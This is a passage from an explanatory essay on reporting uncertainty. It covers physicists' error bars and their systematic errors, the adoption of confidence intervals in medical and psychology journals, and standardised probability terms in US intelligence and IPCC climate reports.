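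Measurements disagreed most in the comparisons between laboratories, where each laboratory measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer or the others' results. These comparisons included difficult work in chemistry and toxicology, so their results are not directly comparable with those in physics. But Bailey also found that physics results published close together in time agree better than those published far apart, which suggests that shared methods or expectations make results more alike. Henrion and Fischhoff describe a case in which six measurements of a quantity in particle physics, all made before 1973, agreed reasonably well, but later and more accurate ones differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations.

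### Credit now, correction later

A small stated uncertainty benefits an experimenter immediately. Youden wrote that physicists reported their precision partly in the hope that others would give their result more weight. A standard weighted average gives each result a weight of 1/u², where u is its stated uncertainty, so halving u quadruples the result's weight. Physicists also tend to repeat a measurement only when they expect to improve on it. Bailey found that a typical new measurement in nuclear physics claimed half the uncertainty of the best earlier one.

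A systematic error can take years to find. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was wrong by three standard deviations because he used a faulty value for the viscosity of air, and the error went undiscovered for 15 years. In 1996 Germany's national measurement institute reported a value of the gravitational constant, G, that differed from the accepted one by 50 standard uncertainties, and the team needed eight years to find the mistaken assumption behind it. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a ring that held samples in position slipped slowly for 35 years and spoiled several measurements of radioactive half-lives.

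Bailey's data suggest that large disagreements between measurements come more from causes nobody thought of than from physicists shrinking their error bars to win credit. If physicists routinely understated their uncertainties by a similar proportion, the whole curve would be wider, and moderate disagreements would be more common too. Instead, most results agree about as well as they should and a few are wildly wrong. Selective publication does not explain the pattern either, since Bailey estimates that producing one false result at five standard deviations would mean rejecting millions of studies.

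Youden showed that even small, known errors can mislead. Suppose an apparatus has ten components, and each shifts the result up or down by one unit, in a direction fixed by chance. The ten errors partly cancel, but the total error is four units or more in about one case in three, and six or more in about one in nine. Repeating the experiment with the same apparatus gives the same total error. A second laboratory has its own ten errors, which may add up in the opposite direction.

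Youden's remedy was to change the equipment within one laboratory and measure what happened. Cherry works through a version for the gravity experiment with two rules, two clocks and two air pressures. The team would make 16 drops with each of four combinations:

- rule 1, clock A, pressure 1
- rule 1, clock B, pressure 2
- rule 2, clock B, pressure 1
- rule 2, clock A, pressure 2

Each rule, clock and pressure then appears in 32 of the 64 drops. Comparing the first two lines with the last two shows the effect of the rule, and regrouping the lines shows the effect of the clock or the pressure. The Ottawa team also made 64 drops with its two rules but learned about only one source of error. The design replaces part of the experimenter's judgement with a measurement. However, it would not have detected the effect of the trains at the collider unless somebody had thought to vary them.

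Careful comparison helps. Bailey separately examined six leading national laboratories that regularly compare their standards for quantities such as length and mass. Extreme disagreements were much rarer among them than in the other data, though still far more common than they would be under a normal curve. They became common again when the same laboratories did chemical analysis, such as measuring mercury in salmon. Those methods were harder to control, and skill and good intentions were evidently not enough to make up for it.

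Another way to cope is to discount the error bars, as particle physicists do. After many false alarms, they adopted a rule that a discovery needs a result five standard deviations away from what known physics predicts. About 2.4% of their results disagree by that much, so Bailey regards the rule as a sensible allowance for errors that the stated uncertainties leave out. If the stated uncertainties covered every error, the rule would be absurdly strict.

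### Safe or precise error bars

Physicists have disagreed about whether to make error bars longer. Grégis describes a dispute over the recommended constants in which a critic, Bender, treated an uncertainty as a safe claim about accuracy. People who rely on a constant want a range that will still hold after the next measurement. Taylor, who helped produce the recommended values, defended the existing approach. On Grégis's reading, the defenders accepted that some values would prove wrong and relied on physicists to find and correct the errors over time.

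Shorter error bars make mistakes easier to detect. Suppose two laboratories measure the same quantity and get 10.0 and 10.6. If each states an uncertainty of 0.1, the results differ by more than four combined uncertainties, and both teams have reason to look for a mistake. If each cautiously states 0.5 instead, the results appear to agree and the mistake may go unnoticed.

This argument works for researchers who will compare the results and investigate, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to use the number today. Grégis identifies two uses of an uncertainty, comparing results and combining them. Short bars cause a problem in combining results too, because a result with too small an uncertainty gets too much weight in the average. An experimenter who lengthens the bar to be safe is also misreporting the uncertainty. It is better to state the uncertainty one believes and list its components.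 A researcher can then look for the weak component, and a cautious user can add a margin.

### Inquiry that produces no number

Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, argue that examining what could have gone wrong is an essential part of measuring, whether or not that examination produces a number. Their examples are three measurements of the speed of light.

In 1728 James Bradley derived a value for the speed of light from small yearly shifts in the apparent positions of stars. He put the uncertainty of those positions at two seconds of arc but did not calculate the resulting uncertainty in the speed of light. In 1849 Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed by sending light through the gaps of a spinning toothed wheel to a distant mirror and back. He averaged 28 measurements and checked that the result stayed consistent when the aperture, the distance and the wheel's speed changed,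 but he stated no uncertainty.

In 1876, Marie Alfred Cornu repeated Fizeau's method of measuring the speed of light and wrote a 300-page report, with at least 75 pages on possible errors. Cornu gave the speed as 300,400 ± 300 km/s. The ±300 was the 0.1% precision Cornu had aimed for, not a sum of the errors discussed in the report. Cornu argued that each source of error was small enough to allow that precision.

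Beauchemin and Staley conclude that all three did comparable work, in that each investigated what might change the result and so gave other scientists grounds for relying on it under different conditions. This is a persuasive account of why Fizeau's measurement was useful. A reader learns much less from "±300" alone than from a list of what Cornu checked.

Cornu's stated uncertainty could still be checked in a way that the 75 pages could not. The speed of light is now fixed at 299,792.458 km/s, so Cornu was wrong by about 608 km/s, twice the stated uncertainty. Fizeau gave no range, so nobody can tell whether Fizeau was overconfident. Henrion and Fischhoff, and later Bailey, could measure physicists' overconfidence only because so many physicists had stated their uncertainty as a number.

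## Confidence intervals in medical and psychology journals

Physicists routinely attach error bars to their measurements. For much of the twentieth century, researchers in medicine and psychology reported whether a result was "statistically significant", which is cruder. Reformers in both fields urged them to report confidence intervals instead. Medical researchers began doing so in large numbers in the 1980s, but most psychologists did not change until the 2010s.

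By convention, a result is called statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies.

### What "not significant" hides

In *Confidence intervals permit, but do not guarantee, better inference than statistical significance*, Coulson, Healey and colleagues (2010) describe two small hypothetical trials that compare a new insomnia treatment with the current one. A positive number favours the new treatment.

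| Trial | Patients | Average advantage | P-value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44 | 3.61 | 0.02 | 0.61 to 6.61 |
| Second | 36 | 2.23 | 0.22 | −1.41 to 5.87 |
| Both combined | 80 | 3.05 | 0.008 | 0.81 to 5.29 |

The second trial's interval runs from a slight disadvantage to an advantage of 5.87, so the trial was too small to settle whether the treatment works. The interval also covers most of the first trial's interval, and the difference between the two results has a p-value of 0.55, so chance could easily have produced it. Together, the trials give stronger evidence for the treatment than either does alone. A reader who looks only at significance would think that the trials contradict each other, and might conclude from the second that the treatment doesn't work.

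A reader can still work out the result of the significance test from the interval. Altman and colleagues explained the connection in 1983, in a passage that the European Food Safety Authority quotes in its *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence*. If a difference is significant at the 5% level, the 95% interval excludes zero. The interval also shows the smallest and largest effects that fit the data.

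These intervals account only for chance, not for systematic errors such as a flaw in how the researchers chose their patients. Bailey's comparison of published measurements, which included medical results, suggests that 95% intervals in medical journals miss the true value more than 5% of the time.

### How medical editors changed the rules

Significance tests were once a reform too. *Should Psychology Abandon p Values and Teach CIs Instead?* (Fidler, 2006) traces their spread in medicine to the 1950s, when antibiotics, steroids and other new drugs were arriving and doctors had to decide quickly which ones worked. Reformers thought that relying on individual physicians' recommendations was slow and left too much room for bias and for pressure from drug companies. Significance tests seemed efficient and objective. In three leading medical journals, the share of articles using them rose from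 18% in 1950 to 51% in 1970. By then some researchers worried that the field relied on the tests too heavily, and that statisticians rather than physicians now decided what an experiment had shown.

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made the most dramatic attempt to reverse this. As an assistant editor of the *American Journal of Public Health* from 1984, he wrote to authors revising their papers and told them to remove every reference to hypothesis tests and statistical significance. *Editors Can Lead Researchers to Confidence Intervals, but Can't Make Them Think* (Fidler, Thomason and colleagues, 2004) examined 594 of the journal's articles. The share that relied on p-values alone fell from 63% in 1982 to about 5% in 1986, while the share with confidence intervals rose from 10% to 54%. About 40% of the 1986 articles therefore had neither, compared with 27% in 1982, so some authors may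 have deleted their p-values without replacing them.

Rothman was even stricter at a later journal, *Epidemiology*, where he wrote of significance tests that "we do not publish them at all". In 2000, more than 90% of its articles reported confidence intervals and none reported a p-value.

The *British Medical Journal* and the *Medical Journal of Australia* made similar reforms in the mid-1980s. In 1988 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which writes common rules for manuscripts, endorsed confidence intervals. Most statistics textbooks didn't explain how to calculate them, so in 1989 Gardner and Altman published one that did, *Statistics with Confidence*, along with software for the calculations. By 2003, about 85% of articles in ten leading medical journals contained confidence intervals.

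Like the Weather Bureau, the editors could set one format for everybody. Once they asked for confidence intervals, omitting an interval became riskier for an author than printing a wide one.

But the editors had less influence over how authors argued. Fidler and colleagues found that very few authors referred to the intervals when discussing their results. An author could print an interval of 0.61 to 6.61 in a table and then write only that the treatment worked. That met the journal's requirement but ignored the possibility that the benefit was tiny.

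Messam, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *The reporting of p values, confidence intervals and statistical significance*, found the same habit in *Preventive Veterinary Medicine*. Of the 985 articles they searched from 1997 to 2017, 44% had intervals in their results tables. Authors usually did not interpret their intervals. In 61% of the discussion sections that contained intervals, authors treated at least some of the intervals as significance tests, though this is a rough figure from a small subsample. Reporting did not improve over the 20 years. Messam and colleagues found no earlier commentary suggesting that veterinary epidemiologists saw a problem, so the journal gives some idea of what happens when nobody presses authors to change.

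### Why psychologists didn't follow

Psychologists had taken up significance tests even more thoroughly than doctors. The tests appeared in 81.5% of articles in four leading psychology journals in 1955 and 1956, and in 98% of empirical articles in ten leading journals in 2003. The field had many critics between those years, and Fidler had collected more than 700 references on reforming psychologists' use of statistics.

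A few editors tried to do what Rothman had done. Geoff Loftus asked for changes at *Memory & Cognition* in 1993, and Philip Kendall did so at the *Journal of Consulting and Clinical Psychology* in 1997. Fidler concludes from later assessments of both initiatives that such policies had limited, short-lived effects that rarely spread to other journals. In 1996 the American Psychological Association appointed a task force on the subject. The task force published guidelines in 1999, and the association revised its publication manual in 2001, again with little apparent effect on the journals.

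The 98% for psychology and the 85% for medicine aren't directly comparable, because the first counts articles with tests, the second counts articles with intervals, and an article can contain both. A survey by the psychologist Geoff Cumming and colleagues allows a fairer comparison. It found intervals in 4% of articles in ten leading psychology journals in 1998 and 11% in 2005–2006, far below the 85% for medicine.

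Part of the explanation is practical. Medical researchers had a textbook and software within a few years of the first editorial policies, but Fidler notes that comparable books for psychologists appeared only in the 2000s. Medical editors also acted together through their international committee, while Loftus and Kendall each controlled one journal.

Psychologists may also have had less to gain from showing their intervals. Their studies were often small, so the intervals were wide. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suspected in 1994 that researchers left them out because they were "so embarrassingly large". Some of Hullman's chart-makers admitted to the same worry about looking unreliable.

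*Confidence Intervals Don't Change How We Think about Data* (Simonsohn, 2014) gives another reason: the size of an effect in a psychology laboratory often means little. In one kind of experiment, volunteers watch a film that makes them angry and then pour hot sauce for somebody else to eat. The researcher wants to know whether anger makes people more aggressive, which a significance test seems to answer. Nobody needs to know how many extra grams the volunteers pour. But a doctor choosing a drug needs to know how much it helps. That question seems obvious to medical readers, which probably made intervals easier to accept in medicine.

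### New rules after 2010

In the 2010s psychologists found that they could not reproduce many published results, and several journals revised their instructions to authors. The Psychonomic Society, which publishes journals of experimental psychology, issued guidelines in 2012. *Meeting the challenge of the Psychonomic Society's 2012 Guidelines* compares papers from 2013 and 2015. Only 18% gave confidence intervals for averages, and just two of the society's 2015 papers gave them for effect sizes.

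*Psychological Science* had more success. From January 2014, its own instructions recommended effect sizes and confidence intervals and directed authors to a tutorial by Cumming. *The influence of journal submission guidelines on authors' reporting of statistics* (Giofrè, Cumming and colleagues, 2017) compared it with the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, whose editors only referred authors to the association's manual. A follow-up with the same main title (Giofrè, Boedker and colleagues, 2022) extended the count to 2020. The table gives the shares of empirical papers with at least one p-value, with at least one confidence interval, and with any interval used to interpret the results.

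| Journal and year | P-value | Interval | Interval interpreted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Psychological Science*, 2013 | 99% | 28% | 2% |
| *Psychological Science*, 2015 | 96% | 70% | 6% |
| *Psychological Science*, 2020 | 91% | 76% | 7% |
| *JEP: General*, 2013 | 100% | 26% | 9% |
| *JEP: General*, 2015 | 100% | 52% | 3% |
| *JEP: General*, 2020 | 97% | 55% | 6% |

A wider shift among psychologists, rather than the new instructions, probably accounts for much of the rise to 70%, because the use of intervals also doubled at the comparison journal, which had not changed its instructions. But the gap that opened between the two journals suggests that specific instructions from a journal work better than a reference to someone else's manual.

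The share in the last column hardly changed. In 2020, about three-quarters of the papers in *Psychological Science* contained an interval, but only one in 15 used one to interpret the results. Even that count was generous, because the researchers included any paper whose authors mentioned how wide an interval was or compared two of them. Psychologists had adopted medicine's habit of reporting intervals, and like medical researchers, they usually didn't discuss them.

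*Journals' instructions to authors*, a 2019 survey across scientific disciplines, found that 3% of journals recommended confidence intervals and 0.3% required them. Journals in the health and life sciences were more likely to mention them.

### The journal that banned both

In February 2015 the editors of *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* went further than Rothman and banned confidence intervals along with significance tests. Trafimow and Marks (2015) explained that a p-value gives the probability of the data if there is no effect, but researchers want the probability that there is no effect, given the data. They saw a similar problem with intervals. The method for computing a 95% interval captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies, but that does not mean a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

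The editors were right about the definitions, but they did not require authors to show uncertainty in any other way. They asked for effect sizes and other descriptive statistics, and encouraged larger samples because these give more stable results. They said they would judge Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior probability, case by case. The American Statistical Association, in its *ASA Comment on a Journal's Ban on Null Hypothesis Statistical Testing* (2015), acknowledged that researchers misuse tests but reported concern among statisticians about the editorial.

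Fricker, Burke and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Statistical Analyses Used in Basic and Applied Social Psychology*, read the 31 articles that the journal published in 2016. Seven of the articles together contained 64 effect sizes expressed as the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Fricker and colleagues calculated approximate p-values from the sample sizes, usually assuming equal group sizes. Half of the 64 effects would not have been significant at the 5% level.

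Authors often described each result carefully and then drew a stronger conclusion elsewhere in the article. One team reported that students who did a psychological exercise earned grades 0.24 standard deviations higher than the others. The p-value would have been 0.064, which is borderline evidence, but the team wrote that such exercises "can yield significant effects in educational contexts". The article gave no interval or p-value that might have led readers to doubt this claim. Banning an often misunderstood measure of uncertainty without replacing it left readers with less information.

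### Abstracts

Many readers see only an article's abstract, where intervals are much rarer. *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of randomized controlled trials, 1975–2021* (Stang and Rothman, 2023) reports a software search of 385,867 abstracts of randomized trials. About 83% contained an interval, a p-value or a statement about significance. Among those, the share with a confidence interval rose from 0.5% in 1975 to 29% in 2021.

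The table sorts these abstracts by the most informative statistic they contained.

| Years | Confidence interval | P-value but no interval | Only a statement about significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1979 | 0.3% | 30.6% | 69.1% |
| 1985–1989 | 2.6% | 48.3% | 49.1% |
| 1995–1999 | 10.7% | 56.5% | 32.7% |
| 2005–2009 | 17.2% | 57.3% | 25.5% |
| 2015–2021 | 26.4% | 52.4% | 21.2% |

Researchers began reporting more information, but mainly by adding p-values. Between 2015 and 2021, 77% of these abstracts still used the language of significance. Since the mid-1990s, CONSORT, the main reporting standard for trials, has recommended reporting a measure of precision such as a confidence interval, but it does not specify whether this should appear in the abstract.

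These percentages are consistent with the 85% for medical articles in 2003. That survey counted intervals anywhere in an article and covered only ten leading journals, whereas Stang and Rothman covered abstracts from all kinds of journals. An author short of space may well keep "significantly better" in the abstract and leave the interval in a table, so someone who reads only the abstract gets the claim without its uncertainty.

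HIV researchers have done better at reporting confidence intervals. *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of major HIV and AIDS journals* (Stang, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) covers 31,665 abstracts from ten journals. Among abstracts that included some statistical inference, the share with a confidence interval rose from 11% in 1988 to 56% in 2022. The 1988 figure is based on only about 45 abstracts, but the later figures are reliable.

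Editorial practice may explain some of this. From 2017 to 2022 the share was 89% at *The Lancet HIV* and 42% at *AIDS and Behavior*, although both journals cover the same field. The subject matter also differs between the two counts. HIV journals publish many observational studies, in which researchers don't assign a treatment, and epidemiologists, who often do such work, adopted intervals early. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that HIV researchers report trials better than other doctors do.

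### How readers interpret intervals

Fidler points out that reformers had hardly tested their promise that confidence intervals would prevent misunderstandings. In one of the first tests, Fidler gave ecology students in Melbourne the results of a small study that had found a sizeable but non-significant effect. When the students saw the results as a significance test, 24 of 55 (44%) wrongly took them as evidence of no effect, compared with 10 of 55 (18%) when the results came with a confidence interval.

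The interval therefore helped readers avoid a serious error that could lead a doctor to discard a useful treatment. But Fidler then asked 180 psychology and ecology students what a confidence interval is. Only 22% chose the right description, a range of plausible values for the population average. That is no better than guessing among the four options. 38% thought it was a range for the sample average, which the researchers already know exactly, and 21% were unsure. Just 16% knew that intervals get narrower as samples get larger.

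These students had little training, but experienced researchers also misread confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, doctors and statistics teachers. Intervals reduced some errors, but many people still misread them. In a Dutch study of 562 students and researchers, only about 2% recognised that all six statements about an interval were false, and experience made almost no difference.

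That test was strict. One of the statements marked false expressed 95% confidence that the true average lay inside the interval, a wording many textbooks would accept. Statisticians disagree about which wordings are correct, and some would object even to Fidler's "plausible values". A doctor who thinks a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value gets the theory wrong but may still make a sensible decision.

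Many researchers believe that if they repeat a study, the new average has a 95% chance of falling inside the original 95% confidence interval. The correct figure is about 83%, because the new average also varies by chance. If the two studies are the same size, the difference between their averages has a standard error √2 times that of either average. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is 1.96/√2, or about 1.39, standard errors of the difference, and that range covers 83% of a normal curve. A researcher who expects 95% will too often treat an ordinary result as a failed replication.

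Coulson and colleagues showed their two insomnia trials to 330 researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience or medical journals, presenting the results as either confidence intervals or significance tests. On a seven-point scale of how consistent the trials were, researchers shown intervals gave an average rating of 4.49, and those shown significance tests gave 4.05, a small difference. How researchers interpreted the intervals mattered more. Of those who interpreted them without mentioning significance, 95% saw that the trials agreed, compared with only 40% of those who mentioned it. The researchers chose for themselves how to read the intervals, so the 95% group may simply have understood statistics better. Only about 15% of those who received the email gave usable replies, so the respondents may not be typical.

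Simonsohn found ten recent psychology articles that used a program producing intervals rather than p-values. In all ten, the researchers only checked whether the interval included zero. One team concluded that there was no effect, although its interval also included large effects. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the low rates of interpretation that Giofrè and colleagues found. In *Some natural solutions to the p-value communication problem* (2017), the statistician Andrew Gelman argues that replacing tests with intervals will not work on its own, because researchers habitually demand more certainty than their data can support.

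### The case for keeping significance tests

Some statisticians and psychologists think it is often reasonable to want a yes-or-no answer. In *Averting journal editors from making fools of themselves* (2022), the psychologist Lakens argued that tests and intervals serve different purposes. Researchers use an interval to estimate how large an effect may be, and a test to help decide whether to claim that there is an effect at all.

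Physiotherapy editors wanted authors to use estimates instead of tests. They advised authors to check whether the whole confidence interval lay above the smallest benefit that patients would find worthwhile, in which case they could call the treatment worthwhile. In response, Lakens correctly points out that this is itself a significance test, with a threshold other than zero. The proposed ban on tests therefore looks confused, although the editors' threshold is more useful to a patient than zero is.

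Significance tests also let researchers limit how often they make false claims. Suppose a trial measures five independent outcomes and the treatment affects none of them. With a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the researchers lower each threshold to 1%, the chance falls to about 5%. Lakens complains that the physiotherapy editors left it unclear whether researchers should then report 99% intervals. They could, and the intervals would keep the same protection while also showing the size of the effect. Limiting false claims is a good reason to set a threshold in advance when somebody has to make a decision, but it doesn't justify reporting only whether the result was significant.

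Lakens quotes the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who sees the main purpose of tests as restraining people's tendency to favour the views they already hold. The overstated conclusions in *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* support this. Lakens goes further, saying that claims in the journal became much more likely to be wrong after the ban. Fricker and colleagues studied only articles from after the ban, so they can show that authors overstated their results but not that this became more common after the ban.

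## Standard words for probability in intelligence and climate reports

An intelligence analyst judging whether one country will invade another seldom has the kind of data that lets medical researchers calculate a confidence interval from a trial. Climate scientists often have to combine models, measurements and judgement. Both groups have usually expressed uncertainty in words such as "likely", and since the 1950s reformers have tried to make these words mean the same thing to every writer and reader.

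### The 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies told senior officials that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent was on the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw such reports. A few days after this one appeared, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds (Kent, 1964, *Words of Estimative Probability*).

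Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ranged from a 20% chance of an attack (odds of 1:4) to an 80% chance (4:1), though they had approved the same sentence. The estimate was the 29th of its kind, and Kent wondered whether the board had spent five months agreeing only on wording.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of standard terms. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. They started again from the numbers and settled on five bands. "Probable", for instance, meant about 75%, give or take 12 points. They reserved "possible" for events that might happen but whose odds analysts could not estimate, so that analysts could distinguish an even chance from an unknown one. They also banned modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct".

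Some colleagues liked the table and others laughed at it. Kent called his firmest opponents "poets". They believed a writer on such matters could convey only a general impression, and one accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". They also argued that many readers were poets too and would miss the exact meaning. Kent admitted this was true and said he deplored it.

The table also lacked support from senior officials. The director of the Weather Bureau had ordered his forecasters to use percentages, but intelligence directors might break the rules themselves. Kent asked who would tell a director that the phrase he had just written was not allowed. Synonyms such as "we believe" and "we doubt" accumulated. The specialists who interpreted aerial photographs had their own scale, on which "possible" meant roughly what Kent called "probable". Kent eventually gave up on an agreed vocabulary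 and settled for nagging his colleagues.

Wark's survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, was published alongside the essay and found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other terms. Analysts also often expressed no doubt at all. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, examined 50 words in the main judgements of US estimates from the 1950s onwards and found that "will" was by far the most common, appearing more than 700 times.

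### The return of the idea after Iraq

In October 2002 a report by US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had continuing programmes for weapons of mass destruction. A research note from the National Intelligence University lists it among reports that stated levels of confidence without explaining them. Partly in response to the error, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring evaluators to check whether intelligence reports properly express their uncertainties. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set common analytic standards in 2007 and revised them in 2015.

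At first the agencies explained their probability terms without numbers. A note published with the National Intelligence Council's *The Iraq Estimate* in January 2007 ranked the terms on a chart but gave no percentages, because precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". "Likely" meant a better than even chance. Analysts wrote "we cannot rule out" when an event was improbable but its consequences were serious enough to mention. They rated their confidence separately as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of their information.

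ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the current directive, also known as ICD 203, assigns percentage ranges to probability terms. Analysts choose between two sets of seven terms that cover the same ranges, so "likely" and "probable" both mean 55–80%. An analyst who mixes the two sets must note that the terms are equivalent. Analysts may not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them. All analysts receive annual training in the standards.

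Agencies must also review their reports against the standards, but the directive contains no instruction to count how often events described as "likely" actually happen. Friedman (2025) notes in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* that US agencies have traditionally resisted collecting such data because it could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

It is unclear how often analysts use the scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalled that only a "tiny percentage" used it. The analyst wants four broad bands instead of seven and objects that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, though most of the existing bands are much wider than that. The analyst also called analysts "quite unlikely" to use the directive's scale and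 added in brackets that this meant less than 30% of the time, which unintentionally supports using numbers.

### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, assesses climate research for governments. The three working groups behind its fourth report (AR4, from 2007) expressed uncertainty differently, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010). One mainly used terms for likelihood, another combined likelihood with confidence, and the third took a different approach. The panel therefore asked those writing its next report to follow the common rules in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

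The table compares the panel's likelihood scale with the two intelligence scales. Kent gave each term a central figure and a margin, which the table shows as a range.

| Term or nearest equivalent | Kent | ODNI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost or virtually certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | – | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely, probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
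| Unlikely, probably not | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | – | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance, exceptionally unlikely | 2–12% | 1–5% | 0–1% |

An event with an 85% chance is "very likely" in a US intelligence report but only "likely" in a report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel's probability ranges also overlap, so a finding with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely".

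Confidence is a separate rating, with five levels from very low to very high. It depends on how good the evidence is and how far the experts agree. The 2007 report found that the ocean's overturning circulation, a vast system of currents, was "very unlikely" to undergo a large abrupt change this century, meaning the chance was below 10%. The writers could have high confidence in that figure if several independent lines of evidence supported it, but they would have low confidence in the same figure if it came from a single model that other experts distrusted. The IPCC gave a simpler example in 2007, which was that one can be highly confident that a tossed coin has an even chance of coming up heads.

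Under the 2010 rules, writers should normally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and they don't have to state that confidence. A reader who sees "very unlikely" alone can therefore assume that good evidence supports it. When the evidence is weaker, writers can give a level of confidence without a likelihood, or just describe the evidence and the degree of agreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues, like Kent, wanted to distinguish ignorance from an even chance, so writers may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

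The rules also address the problem Kent discovered in 1951. Groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so writers might each write down their own assessment before the discussion. If Kent's board had done this, its members would have seen at once that they disagreed.

A serious drawback of the new confidence scale is that nobody can check whether its ratings are calibrated. In 2007 "very high confidence" meant at least a nine in ten chance of being correct, but under the 2010 rules, readers should not interpret confidence as a probability at all. That may be more honest when the evidence doesn't support a number, but if a third of the panel's high-confidence findings turned out to be wrong, people could still disagree about whether that was too many.

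### How readers interpret the panel's words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change prints its table of likelihood terms in its reports, but readers don't necessarily adopt its definitions. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested this on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on the 2007 report and estimated the probability the writers had in mind.

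Some volunteers saw only the sentences, and others could also click a button to open the panel's table. The rest saw sentences with numbers next to each term. The results below combine the first two groups as "words only".

| Term | Panel's meaning | Median estimate, words only | Median estimate, words and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
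| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no numbers, 53% of the estimates fell outside the panel's ranges, compared with 41% when it did. The volunteers' estimates were usually too close to 50%, which made the findings seem less certain than the writers intended. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Access to the table helped only a little. The researchers also asked for the lowest and highest probabilities each term could mean. Only 19% of the ranges from people with the table lay wholly within the panel's, compared with 13% from people without it.

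Some of the confusion may have come from the wording of the sentences. To balance the terms, the researchers had rewritten all three "unlikely" sentences, two of them with awkward double negatives. This can't explain the whole result, because volunteers also misread "very likely", which appeared only in unaltered sentences.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a similar pattern in a much larger study, with nearly 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of interpretations matched the IPCC's definitions when people saw words alone, and 40% did when the sentence also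 gave numbers. The improvement was largest for the most extreme terms.

Oddly, many people missed the intended range even when it was printed in front of them. They may have given their own opinion about the climate instead of the writers' meaning, although Budescu and colleagues found no consistent link between people's attitudes and their answers in the Illinois study. Printing a number helps but does not guarantee that readers will accept it.

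The panel could instead change its definitions to suit its readers. Budescu and other researchers asked Americans what the terms meant in everyday use and used the answers to set new boundaries. About 40% of British and Australian interpretations matched these boundaries, compared with 26% for the panel's definitions. But "very likely" would then cover a wider range, so readers could no longer tell from the term alone that the chance was above 90%. Budescu therefore recommends printing a range beside every term and letting writers narrow it when they know more, as in "likely (65–75%)".

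### Scoring real intelligence forecasts

Once analysts attach numbers to their words, researchers can check their calibration. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. Its analysts gave each forecast a probability. For example, they judged two countries "very unlikely [1/10]" to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Experts then determined what had happened.

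The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. The average Brier score was 0.074, against 0.240 for always forecasting the base rate. Most of this improvement came from resolution. The analysts were fairly well calibrated and erred mainly towards underconfidence. Events they gave high probabilities happened more often than forecast, and events they gave low probabilities happened less often.

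Mandel and Barnes calculated that the unit could have improved its calibration by making its numbers more extreme, turning 75% into 90% and 25% into 10%. This would have cut the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But they tested the adjustment on the same forecasts they fitted it to, so it would probably work less well on new ones.

The analysts were more underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes see this as professional caution, and they note that the analysts rarely used probabilities near 50% to avoid committing themselves. The 94% is harder to interpret because any well-informed person might have got many of the forecasts right, and nobody else made predictions on the same questions for comparison.

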